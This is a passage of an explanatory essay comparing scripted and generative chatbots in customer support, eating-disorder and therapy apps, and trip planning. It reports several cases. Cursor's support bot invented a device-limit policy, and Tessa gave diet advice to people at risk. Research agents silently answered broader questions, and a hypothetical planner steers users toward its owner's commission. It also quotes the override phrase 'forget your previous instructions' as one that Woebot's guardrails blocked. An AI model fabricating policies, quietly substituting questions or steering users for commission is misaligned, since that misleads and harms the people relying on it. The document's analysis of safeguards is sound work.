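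The difference could matter in a later case. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted by National Magazine, asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice if you know that such systems can be unreliable, a question that Moffatt's case did not settle. A company could argue that a customer who had seen a notice that replies may contain mistakes was unreasonable to rely on them.

### Cursor's invented login policy

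There is no such doubt about the support bot for Cursor, a program that helps people write code. In April 2025 some users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. Those who emailed the company got a reply from the bot, signed "Sam", saying this was expected. According to eWeek, which quoted a Reddit post that has since disappeared, Sam described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

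Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, apologised on Reddit and confirmed customers could use as many machines as they liked. The logouts came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, quoting The Register, reports that Truell refunded the developer who had raised the issue and said Anysphere now labelled AI replies in its support email.

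Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody has published a count. Some also complained that the company had not told them Sam was a machine. The new label deals with that complaint and may prompt a few more people to question an odd reply. But it doesn't help users tell whether a login policy is real, and Moffatt believed Air Canada's chatbot despite knowing it was a chatbot.

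The invented policy was persuasive because a security rule would explain the logouts that Cursor users had seen. A scripted system with no entry for this problem would probably have replied that it did not understand, or sent a link to the help pages. This would have annoyed users, but it would not have led them to cancel subscriptions over a rule that did not exist.

Users can also get stuck in a loop with a language model. Another Cursor customer told Goldman that support sent the same unhelpful reply several times when an error would not clear. The customer thought the reply was probably AI-generated and stopped using the product.

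### One repeated error or many different ones

If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, everyone who reached that reply about bereavement fares received the same false sentence until someone edited it. A language model can answer one customer correctly and invent a rule for the next. If 1,000 customers ask about a refund policy, a script with a wrong entry misleads all of them, while a model that gets the answer wrong 1% of the time misleads about ten and may give each of them a different wrong answer.

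The script does more damage in this example, but its mistake is much easier to find. A tester who asks the question once and compares the reply with the policy will see it. With the model, the chance that a tester sees no error in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, a tester who ran 100 conversations would miss the problem 37% of the time, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. The tester also has to think of the question. Anysphere's staff had little reason to test the bot on a device limit they had never introduced.

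A generative system can also mislead many people in the same way, as a script can, but with a claim that no employee has written or read. Several Cursor users received the false explanation, perhaps because they described the same symptom and the model gave the same explanation a high probability each time.

Scripted and generative systems also need different corrections. Air Canada could fix its chatbot by rewriting one reply. Anysphere could add a sentence to its bot's instructions saying that there is no device limit, which would make that mistake less likely but would not stop the bot from inventing a rule about refunds.

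Customers also need to be able to prove what a chatbot promised. If the chatbot is scripted, the company can look up the stored reply, and anyone can check it by asking the question again. A generative chatbot may give the next person a different answer, so a customer who has not kept a copy depends on the company's logs.

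## Tessa and Woebot: from scripted to generated replies

Outsiders can't check whether Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, but two American mental health chatbots had both scripted and generative versions. Tessa, which was designed to prevent eating disorders, began as a script, and the company that ran it added a language model while the public was using it. Woebot taught exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its maker tested a generative version in a randomised trial but apparently never released it to the public.

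### Tessa's script

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online CBT programme for women at risk of an eating disorder. The programme worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but moderators were too expensive for a programme meant to reach many people. Psychologists at several American universities therefore wrote a chatbot version called Body Positive. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran it on its chatbot platform.

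*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa's introduction and eight conversations, which covered topics such as the thin ideal, exercise, critical comments and bingeing. Tessa started the conversations in a fixed order and sent prewritten messages by text or Facebook Messenger. Software could classify the tone of a user's answer as positive, negative or unsure and choose a prewritten reply to match. Certain keywords triggered X2AI's own modules, including one for crises and one for swearing.

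Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages, and the team read the transcripts to find bad replies. Many of these were misplaced praise. Tessa asked one user for a few things that made them feel good about themselves, and the user answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. The team changed that reply to thank users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still didn't address the plan not to eat.

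Tessa's crisis module could also start when a user was in no danger. One user wrote that negative conversations about bodies were "only hurting myself", and the module asked about suicide. The user said no, got stuck in a loop, typed "I broke the bot" and never came back. The team kept the crisis module in case of a real emergency, and switched off triggers that the programme did not need.

Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months. After 10 March 2020, the reviewers read another 26,305 user messages and found only a few minor errors, though some repairs caused new bugs.

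### The trial of 700 women

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues then tested Tessa on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 352 of them access to Tessa and put the other 348 on a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the results after three and six months.

Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months, by 0.29 standard deviations, but the difference was no longer significant at six. Tessa had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted the thin ideal. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with Tessa at three months and 2.13 times as high at six (95% confidence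 interval 1.26 to 3.59).

That last result matters most for a prevention programme, though the interval includes a much smaller benefit. The waiting list is a weak comparison, because women who get any programme may improve because of the attention or because they expect to. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advised the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), told The Hospitalist (2022) that the design made it hard to judge Tessa against other treatments. NEDA, a US charity, had helped to fund the trial. The results applied only to the script the women had used.

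### The diet advice

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI to write answers that were not in the script, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it was moving from the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, towards automated help from Tessa. NEDA later denied that Tessa was a replacement. News of the closure in late May drew many people to Tessa, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Maxwell asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders and got a list that included "healthy eating habits". After further questions, Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds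 a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

Maxwell posted about the conversation online. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* reports that NEDA at first dismissed the complaint. NEDA later deleted its statement. It took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

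This was ordinary diet advice, whereas Cursor's bot invented its login policy. Maxwell said that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that the feature used only authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers, and that Tessa had recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Those precautions make false statements less likely but do little to protect someone whom ordinary diet advice would harm, since authoritative sources on losing weight usually address people who would benefit from it.

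NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick Tessa during a 600% surge in traffic. Thompson told VentureBeat (*eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*) that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, had been off-message. But the total includes messages on every subject, so the percentage doesn't show how often someone who asked about weight got diet tips. Cass said the visitors were asking about weight loss and healthy eating, which people worried about their eating would also ask about without trying to trick anyone.

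### Who approved the change, and who wrote the snack line

Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about the generative feature and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson said the arrangement had "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract, under which the charity got Tessa for free. Both accounts could be partly true if the contract allowed general upgrades and nobody at NEDA realised what this one did, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract.

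At first, even the people closest to Tessa could not explain the diet advice. Fitzsimmons-Craft told WIRED, in *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), that the advice was not in the team's programme and that it was unclear how it had got there. Thompson quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered it. Rauws later told reporters about the 2022 feature.

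The source of a reply that drew an earlier complaint is also disputed. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder association. Tessa had encouraged her to choose a healthy snack, such as fruit, over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The line soon disappeared. Rauws says it was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says the research team did not write it.

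These statements are compatible. Chan and colleagues describe prewritten modules from X2AI's wider platform that ran alongside the researchers' script, so the company's staff could have written the snack line for a general audience. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. Rauws mentioned another bad answer, which the generative feature gave in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant.

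Ostroff told Michigan Public that such language does the same harm whether it comes from rules or from a generative model. That is true for the person reading it, and the original script also had failures, such as the reply to "Don't eat". But the scripted line was easier to correct, because Cass could delete it.

Visitors had good reasons to trust Tessa, because a respected charity offered it and a randomised trial supported it. But neither the charity nor the psychologists had tested the feature that gave the diet advice, so even careful users could rely on Tessa too much.

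### Woebot's script and its first trial

CBS News reported that Woebot Health's staff wrote Woebot's questions and answers and revised them in weekly video meetings. The first version appeared in 2017. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes it as a decision tree that mostly offered suggested answers to click. At some points the user could type freely, and software interpreted the text to choose the next branch. Woebot told new users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

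In one trial, 34 students used Woebot for two weeks and 36 received a link to a free e-book about depression. Afterwards the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire, against 13.7 for the e-book group, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. The trial was small, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, against 9% of the Woebot group. Alison Darcy, who co-wrote the paper, had also founded the company behind Woebot.

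Later trials had similar results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of CBT-based chatbots and found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

### Woebot with and without a language model

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial that Woebot Health began in October 2023. The trial compared generative and scripted versions of Woebot. Both were cut down and had the same features, so the trial came close to isolating the effect of generated replies. A contract research company randomly assigned 81 adults to the generative version and 79 to the scripted one.

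Both versions asked how the user felt and why, then tried to restate the problem and asked whether the restatement was right. A user in a bad mood then did an exercise called Thought Challenger, writing down negative thoughts, finding the distortions in them and writing more balanced ones. A user in a good mood listed three things to be grateful for. The generative version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in 2022, for everything except the gratitude exercise, which used a smaller model.

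Users never exchanged messages directly with the model. Each message they typed went through several checks, or guardrails:

1. Woebot Health's own classifier looked for a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action of that kind. If it found any, the software did not send the message to the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier judged whether the message was on topic. The team had trained it on pairs of Woebot questions and user replies that they had labelled by hand. It let through typos and requests for an example, but not gibberish, unrelated questions or commands such as "forget your previous instructions". For those, the software led the user back to the exercise.
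3. The software put an accepted message into a prompt with a fixed structure, which made it harder for a user's text to pass as an instruction. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. If the model could not answer, it was to apologise and repeat the request.
4. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model, ran filters over both the prompt and the reply to catch hateful, sexually violent or self-harm content.
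5. Woebot's software checked that the reply had the required format and contained no word from a banned list. Only then did the user see it.

Only the third step depended on the language model following instructions, so the design was a hybrid.

A question about calories in the middle of Thought Challenger would probably have failed the second check. Cass had added Tessa's generative feature to answer questions outside the script, so a check like this would have stopped it from doing much of that. Woebot's designers avoided the problem by giving the model a few narrow tasks, but this removed most of the freedom that makes a language model useful in conversation.

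### What the trial found

| Measure | Generative | Scripted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot after three days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems reflected accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |

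The two versions differed most in how accurately they reflected the user's problem. Two reviewers counted how often a user confirmed that Woebot had understood. In the published example, a user says their day was stressful and they are depressed. Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down and asks if that is right. The user types "pretty much".

This counts as a success, but the task is easy, because a language model can paraphrase almost anything and people tend to accept a fair paraphrase of what they have just said. ELIZA got some of its effect by repeating users' words back to them. The scripted Woebot had to fit each problem into a category its writers had thought of, and users rejected the result 80 times. The generative version clearly made fewer mistakes of this kind, but users' agreement that a summary is right does not show that the next exercise helped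 them.

Better paraphrasing did not noticeably increase people's satisfaction or strengthen their bond with Woebot. They may not have known which version they had. About 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, compared with 34% of the scripted group. If participants had to choose one of the two, about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative version.

After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They recorded four other unwanted replies, three of them in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, a user said only that they felt "hungover", and Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". That reply broke none of the four rules, though a cheerful remark about heavy drinking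 could do more harm in a mental health app than a mild swear word. The paper's discussion section calls the Spanish replies guardrail breaks, which contradicts its reported result of zero breaks.

Zero failures in 2,207 replies is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.14%, or one in 740, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that sent a million replies could produce more than a thousand failures. The calculation treats the replies as independent, although many went to the same users. The trial also excluded people who had planned or attempted suicide in the past year, and they are among the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

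All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and company staff judged the replies. The trial was too small for reliable statistical comparisons, so Campellone and colleagues reported the differences without testing them. They also did not compare changes in depression or anxiety. The trial supports using a model for narrow tasks with several checks in place, but it cannot show whether generated replies treat people more effectively than scripted ones.

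### Why Woebot closed

In April 2025 Woebot Health announced that it would retire the app on 30 June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Darcy told Aguilar, in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of getting permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market Woebot as a treatment. The FDA also had no guidance on how to test products based on language models, so the company was unsure how to get a generative version approved. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something that would not need the FDA's permission.

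Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, see Woebot's closure partly as a sign that people now prefer generative systems. The market may have such a preference, but Darcy's account gives only limited support for this explanation of the closure, because the company's trouble with the FDA began before it tried to add generative AI.

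In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative devices for mental health. The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available generative tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Many people also use those tools for mental health. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice, most of them without telling anyone. They also cite Moore and colleagues, who found that widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts.

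### Trials of freer conversation

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, gives a language model much more freedom than Woebot did. Users can talk openly about whatever troubles them, and the model writes replies based on newer forms of CBT. Its trial enrolled 210 adults with major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Golden and Aboujaoude report that symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot's users than among people on a waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Participants sent an average of 260 messages and rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

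The Dartmouth trial is better evidence of benefit than the Woebot trial because it measured symptoms. But participants knew they were getting treatment and reported their own symptoms, the only comparison was a waiting list, and no independent team has repeated the trial. People also supervised the chatbot. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed every message before participants saw it, but an Associated Press caption in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* describes a person monitoring the chatbot and intervening after a harmful or unsound reply. Either way, the trial tested a language model with human supervision, so a company that released the model alone could not count on the same safety.

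Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on Therabot, also co-wrote a description of Tessa's script. He called for "much greater caution" across the field, as quoted in Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape*.

Comparing a therapy chatbot with an ordinary chatbot is a more demanding test than comparing it with a waiting list, because it can show whether the therapeutic design adds anything. In the pilot study *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. With about 60 people in each group, a trial can easily miss a moderate difference between the two chatbots.

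Scripted systems now also have to meet expectations that ChatGPT created. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People* (Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested MYLO, which asks prewritten questions to help users explore a problem. When 24 young Australians tried it in late 2023, they said they had expected something like ChatGPT. Only 13 stayed to the end. Distress about their problems fell by about one standard deviation over the four weeks, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to MYLO.

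Eating disorder services also still use scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted chatbot that went into public use in both countries after Tessa was withdrawn.

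## Planning a trip together with a user

Planning a trip is more open-ended than Woebot's exercises. A traveller may begin with a vague wish, find out what they want by looking at options, and then drop something they had insisted on. Researchers have built dialogue systems for trip planning since the 1970s, first with forms and later with language models.

### GUS and the traveller who knows where to go

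In 1977, Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described GUS, the Genial Understander System. It acted as a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. The researchers conceded that there were much more convenient ways to plan a trip, but they wanted to study natural dialogue. They assumed that the client would be "sympathetic and highly cooperative".

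*Dialog system design* (Maas, 2022), a set of Stanford lecture slides, reprints a conversation with GUS. The client asks to go to San Diego on 28 May, which fills the destination and date slots at once. GUS asks what time the client wants to leave. The client says they must be there before 10 am, and GUS offers a flight that lands at 9.15. The client asks about the next flight, learns that it lands at 10.00, and takes the earlier one. GUS then asks for a name, confirms the flight and arranges the return. The client gives the name Dan Bobrow, so this cooperative client was probably one of GUS's makers.

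GUS handled answers to questions it had not asked well, while the simplest phone systems ignore or misread anything except a direct answer. But each slot in GUS needed a value of a fixed type, so a destination had to be a city and a date had to have a month and a day.

A traveller might type "somewhere warm by the sea, maybe in spring, if it isn't too expensive". No part of this fits the form, and a system built like GUS can do little except ask for the city again. Adding slots for climate and price wouldn't help someone willing to give up the warmth for a direct flight, because a slot holds a value but can't record the conditions under which another value would be acceptable. Jurafsky and Martin describe a restaurant system from 2010 that recognised a request for an alternative as a separate kind of message, but it still described restaurants by the slots in its form.

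Between 2013 and 2017, start-ups such as GoButler tried to do without forms. Customers could text any request, and human staff handled it. The companies hoped to collect enough conversations to automate the work. According to Maas, software managed the simpler requests, but a person often had to carry out the others. Most of the assistants that survived handled a single kind of task.

### A shared score for the finished plan

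*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) describes planning as a conversation between partners who know different things and must reach a decision together. The assistant knows the places, prices and travel times, and the user knows what they like. The assistant's database is too long to read out, and most people could not list all their preferences, so each has to work out what is worth saying or asking.

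A plan's score adds up the value of every place in it and every journey between places:

score(plan) = sum of value(place) + sum of value(journey)

Journeys usually have negative values because they take time. The value of a place depends on its features and on how much the user cares about each one:

value(place) = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The assistant can look up the features, but only the user knows the weights. Both partners receive the same reward, which is the plan's score less the cost of talking:

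reward = score(plan) − sum of cost(message)

An assistant that finds the perfect plan after twenty questions can therefore do worse than one that finds a good plan after two.

### One question that changes the plan

Suppose a visitor has time for two places in an afternoon and has told the assistant that they like art and views. A gallery is worth 6 points to them. A tower and a riverside park, which both have views, are worth 5 points each, and an aquarium is worth nothing. If the visitor is bringing a small child, the park and the aquarium are each worth 7 points more. Every ten minutes of travel subtracts one point.

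| Plan | Travel cost | Score without a child | Score with a child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallery and tower | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gallery and park | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Gallery and aquarium | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Tower and park | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Tower and aquarium | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Park and aquarium | 1 | 4 | 18 |

The assistant thinks there is a one in four chance that the visitor has a child with them. If it does not ask, its best choice is the gallery and the tower, which score 10 either way. Asking costs one point. Three times in four the answer is no and the plan stays the same, but one time in four the assistant can switch to the park and the aquarium. The average reward is:

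0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 − 1 = 11

So the question is worth asking. A question about live music would also lose the assistant a point, but it wouldn't help if none of the four places has any. The assistant can tell which question is useful because it knows the options. The visitor may never have heard of the aquarium, and so has no particular reason to mention the child.

### How people and GPT-3 did

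Lin and colleagues turned this idea into three games. In the first, two players match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each player sees about 40% of the scores for how well a reviewer fits a paper. The two players' scores are on different scales, so they have to talk in terms such as "much better". In the second, an assistant searches a database and proposes three places in a city to a user with ten preferences. The user sees a score for each proposal, because people often know how they feel about a plan even if they could not have described it beforehand. In the third, an assistant talks separately to two travellers who want to arrive at about the same time. It can see their flights and work calendars but not their private appointments.

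Pairs of people played 409 games, which typically took about eight minutes each. They averaged roughly 90% of the best possible score in the first two games and close to 100% in the third.

The team then had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, the model that Woebot Health also used) play the assistant in 77 conversations with 13 people. These conversations were longer than those between people, and the plans were worse. GPT-3 asked general questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?", repeated similar proposals and invented flights. It sometimes ignored a user who said several times that they could not fly on Friday.

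GPT-3 asked poor questions, but it also failed to work out the best plan from what it had been told. In another test, the team gave it a whole conversation between two people, up to the final proposal. In the itinerary game, its proposals still scored well below the human ones. GPT-3's scores are now of historical interest, but asking the right question and working out the best plan remain separate skills.

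### Asking questions and showing plans

Travellers often cannot answer the questions they get from a form or a chatbot. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers. The travellers also tried Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner for about half an hour each in the summer of 2024. One traveller knew what sort of hotel she liked but could not describe it, so she preferred to browse until she recognised it. Another, travelling with a child, ruled out a restaurant only after a reviewer called it the noisiest they had ever been to.

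The travel agents asked questions to find out what their clients wanted. One asked new clients about memorable moments on past trips and, when they described a meal in Paris, concluded that food mattered to them. Another asked clients who liked hiking whether they meant paved paths or mountain trails. The AI tools tended to produce an itinerary straight away. One traveller who mentioned a general interest in museums got four museum visits in three days, and another who asked for short trails got cycling routes.

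These were brief sessions with tools from 2024, but tests of newer models show a similar weakness. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that rule out trips the traveller would like. Someone may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but be happy with one rated 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. A planner that treats 3.8 as a fixed rule will never offer the cheaper restaurant.

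The team gave simulated travellers hidden preferences that included one such trade-off. Fourteen AI agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, could revise each request before a separate planner searched for a trip. They could get feedback up to ten times, counting both answers from the traveller and reactions to a plan. The table shows how often, across 88 requests, the planner then found a trip that the traveller would accept.

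| What the planner received | Acceptable trips |
| --- | --- |
| No preferences | 8% |
| The original request | 12% |
| A request revised by an agent | 10% to 47%, depending on the agent |
| The original request plus the right trade-off | 55% |

Three quarters of the agents' actions were asking questions or checking plans without the traveller, and only a tenth were showing the traveller a plan. Zhang and colleagues then restricted Gemini 3.6 Flash to one method at a time. When it could only ask about preferences, the planner found an acceptable trip for 22% of requests. When it could only show plans that didn't meet the original request and revise the request after each reaction, the planner found an acceptable trip for 35%.

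That is a clear advantage over asking alone, but agents using the same model with no restriction already reached 31% to 36%. Showing unusual plans helped the agent find what the request had wrongly excluded, but it also led the agent to accept many trips the traveller would refuse.

Newer models still ask few useful questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the benchmark, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

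Asking more often won't fix this on its own. In *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer. It succeeded as often as GPT-5 on programming tasks but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

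Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward an agent during training for questions whose answers change what it does next. They take the agent's actual next action and calculate how likely it was with the user's answer in the context and with the answer hidden:

gain = average of [log P(next action, answer shown) − log P(next action, answer hidden)]

The average is over the word pieces that make up the action. If someone asks for a flight next week, learning the departure airport makes one search far more likely, so that question gets a high reward. The answer to a question about live music probably wouldn't change the search. This method resembles the reasoning about the child and the aquarium, except that an answer can change the agent's next step without improving the trip. Kong and colleagues therefore combine this reward with one for completing the task. They report results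 14% to 16% better than similar training methods without this reward.

An agent that doesn't ask about missing details has to guess them, and the user may not notice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three research agents on questions that lacked important details. The agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without telling the user that anything was missing. A traveller could over-rely on such an answer even if every fact in it were true. GUS, by contrast, had to ask about any empty slot before it could book.

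The reward formula also penalizes every message, which does not suit everyone. *AlterAtlas* (2026) interviewed seven people who plan trips at least once a month. One said that an AI planner would need "constant user input" to succeed, and all seven saw checking the plan as part of coming to trust it. People like these benefit from some of the conversation, because they learn about the destination and find out whether the plan is sound.

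### When the user also has to act

A trip planner sometimes needs the user to do something, such as check a passport's expiry date or ask a friend about their holidays. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of cooperation in technical support for mobile phones. The agent can look up a customer's account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. The agent succeeds if the phone works at the end, and it should follow the company's policy along the way. Hybrid systems such as Agent Script enforce such policies with fixed rules.

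In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telephone tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent controlled the phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in getting another party to carry out the repair. This result is more lasting than the individual scores, because newer models have replaced all three.

### Simulated users and real ones

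Most recent tests use a language model to play the user because it is cheap and doesn't get tired. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results hold for people. They used the shopping tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, such as returning or changing an order. The agent was always GPT-4o.

When the team changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

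Five attempts give a rough estimate, so bad luck may explain some of the zeros. It can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% on the full set of tasks and chance alone would more likely have raised the figure. But there were only three tasks at each difficulty level, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other tasks.

The simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. Testing with them also hid differences between groups of users, which a company could miss if it used only simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%.

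Simulated users can also make a good question look useless. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

To compare their simulated travellers with people, Zhang and colleagues asked twenty participants to choose between pairs of plans on behalf of a described traveller, and 76% of the choices matched the simulation. This supports the simulated travellers' judgement of finished plans, but it does not test how they converse. The simulated travellers' preferences also never change, whereas the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed formed theirs as they looked around. The advantage of showing plans over asking about preferences fits what the interviewed travellers did, but its size with real people is uncertain.

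### What the planner learns and what it shows

Decision-oriented dialogue assumes that the assistant and the user share one reward, but a travel company may also earn commission. Suppose the gallery pays the company a commission worth 4 points, and the visitor has said they are bringing a child. The park and the aquarium are still best for the visitor, at 18 points. The gallery and the park are worth 15 to the visitor but 19 to the company, including the commission. An assistant that maximises the company's total will recommend the gallery and the park, and it can truthfully say that the park is good for children. The visitor loses 3 points, even though the plan seems to take account of what they said.

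A persuader would want to know the same things about a traveller as a good planner. Knowing the traveller's budget and which requirements they will give up helps a planner find a better trip that they can afford. A seller can use the same knowledge to decide how much to try to charge and which requirements to press the traveller to drop. Lin and colleagues mention earlier research that modelled users' preferences to argue more persuasively. One of the task collections that Kong and colleagues use includes both travel planning and persuasion. Their reward for informative questions is the same whether the agent uses the answer to choose a hotel or its next argument.

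The planner also determines which options the user sees. In Lin and colleagues' itinerary game, only the assistant can make proposals. One of the travellers who tried Gemini found through a Google search that his destination had a well-known zoo, which Gemini had left out. He said of planning with AI, "I would have never known that there is a famous zoo". Nothing suggests that the omission was commercially motivated, but a deployer with a commercial motive could produce the same result. Experiments with shopping chatbots have measured how much such steering changes what people buy.

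Showing people plans outside their request helped Gemini 3.6 Flash find acceptable trips, but salespeople use the same method to move customers to more expensive products. It serves the traveller if the planner picks those plans by the traveller's score. The traveller usually cannot tell from the conversation whether it does. GUS's client could ask for the next flight because everyone knows that a timetable has one, but a visitor who has never heard of the aquarium is unlikely to ask why it is missing.

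## Selling by script and by generated conversation: two field experiments

Two large field experiments measured how well chatbots sell to real customers. In the first, published in 2019, a chatbot made structured phone calls about loans. In the second, from 2023, a generative chatbot answered shoppers' questions on a retail platform. Each sold about as much as competent human staff, though the loan chatbot did so only when customers did not know it was a machine. Neither experiment compared a scripted seller with a generative one.

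### The loan calls

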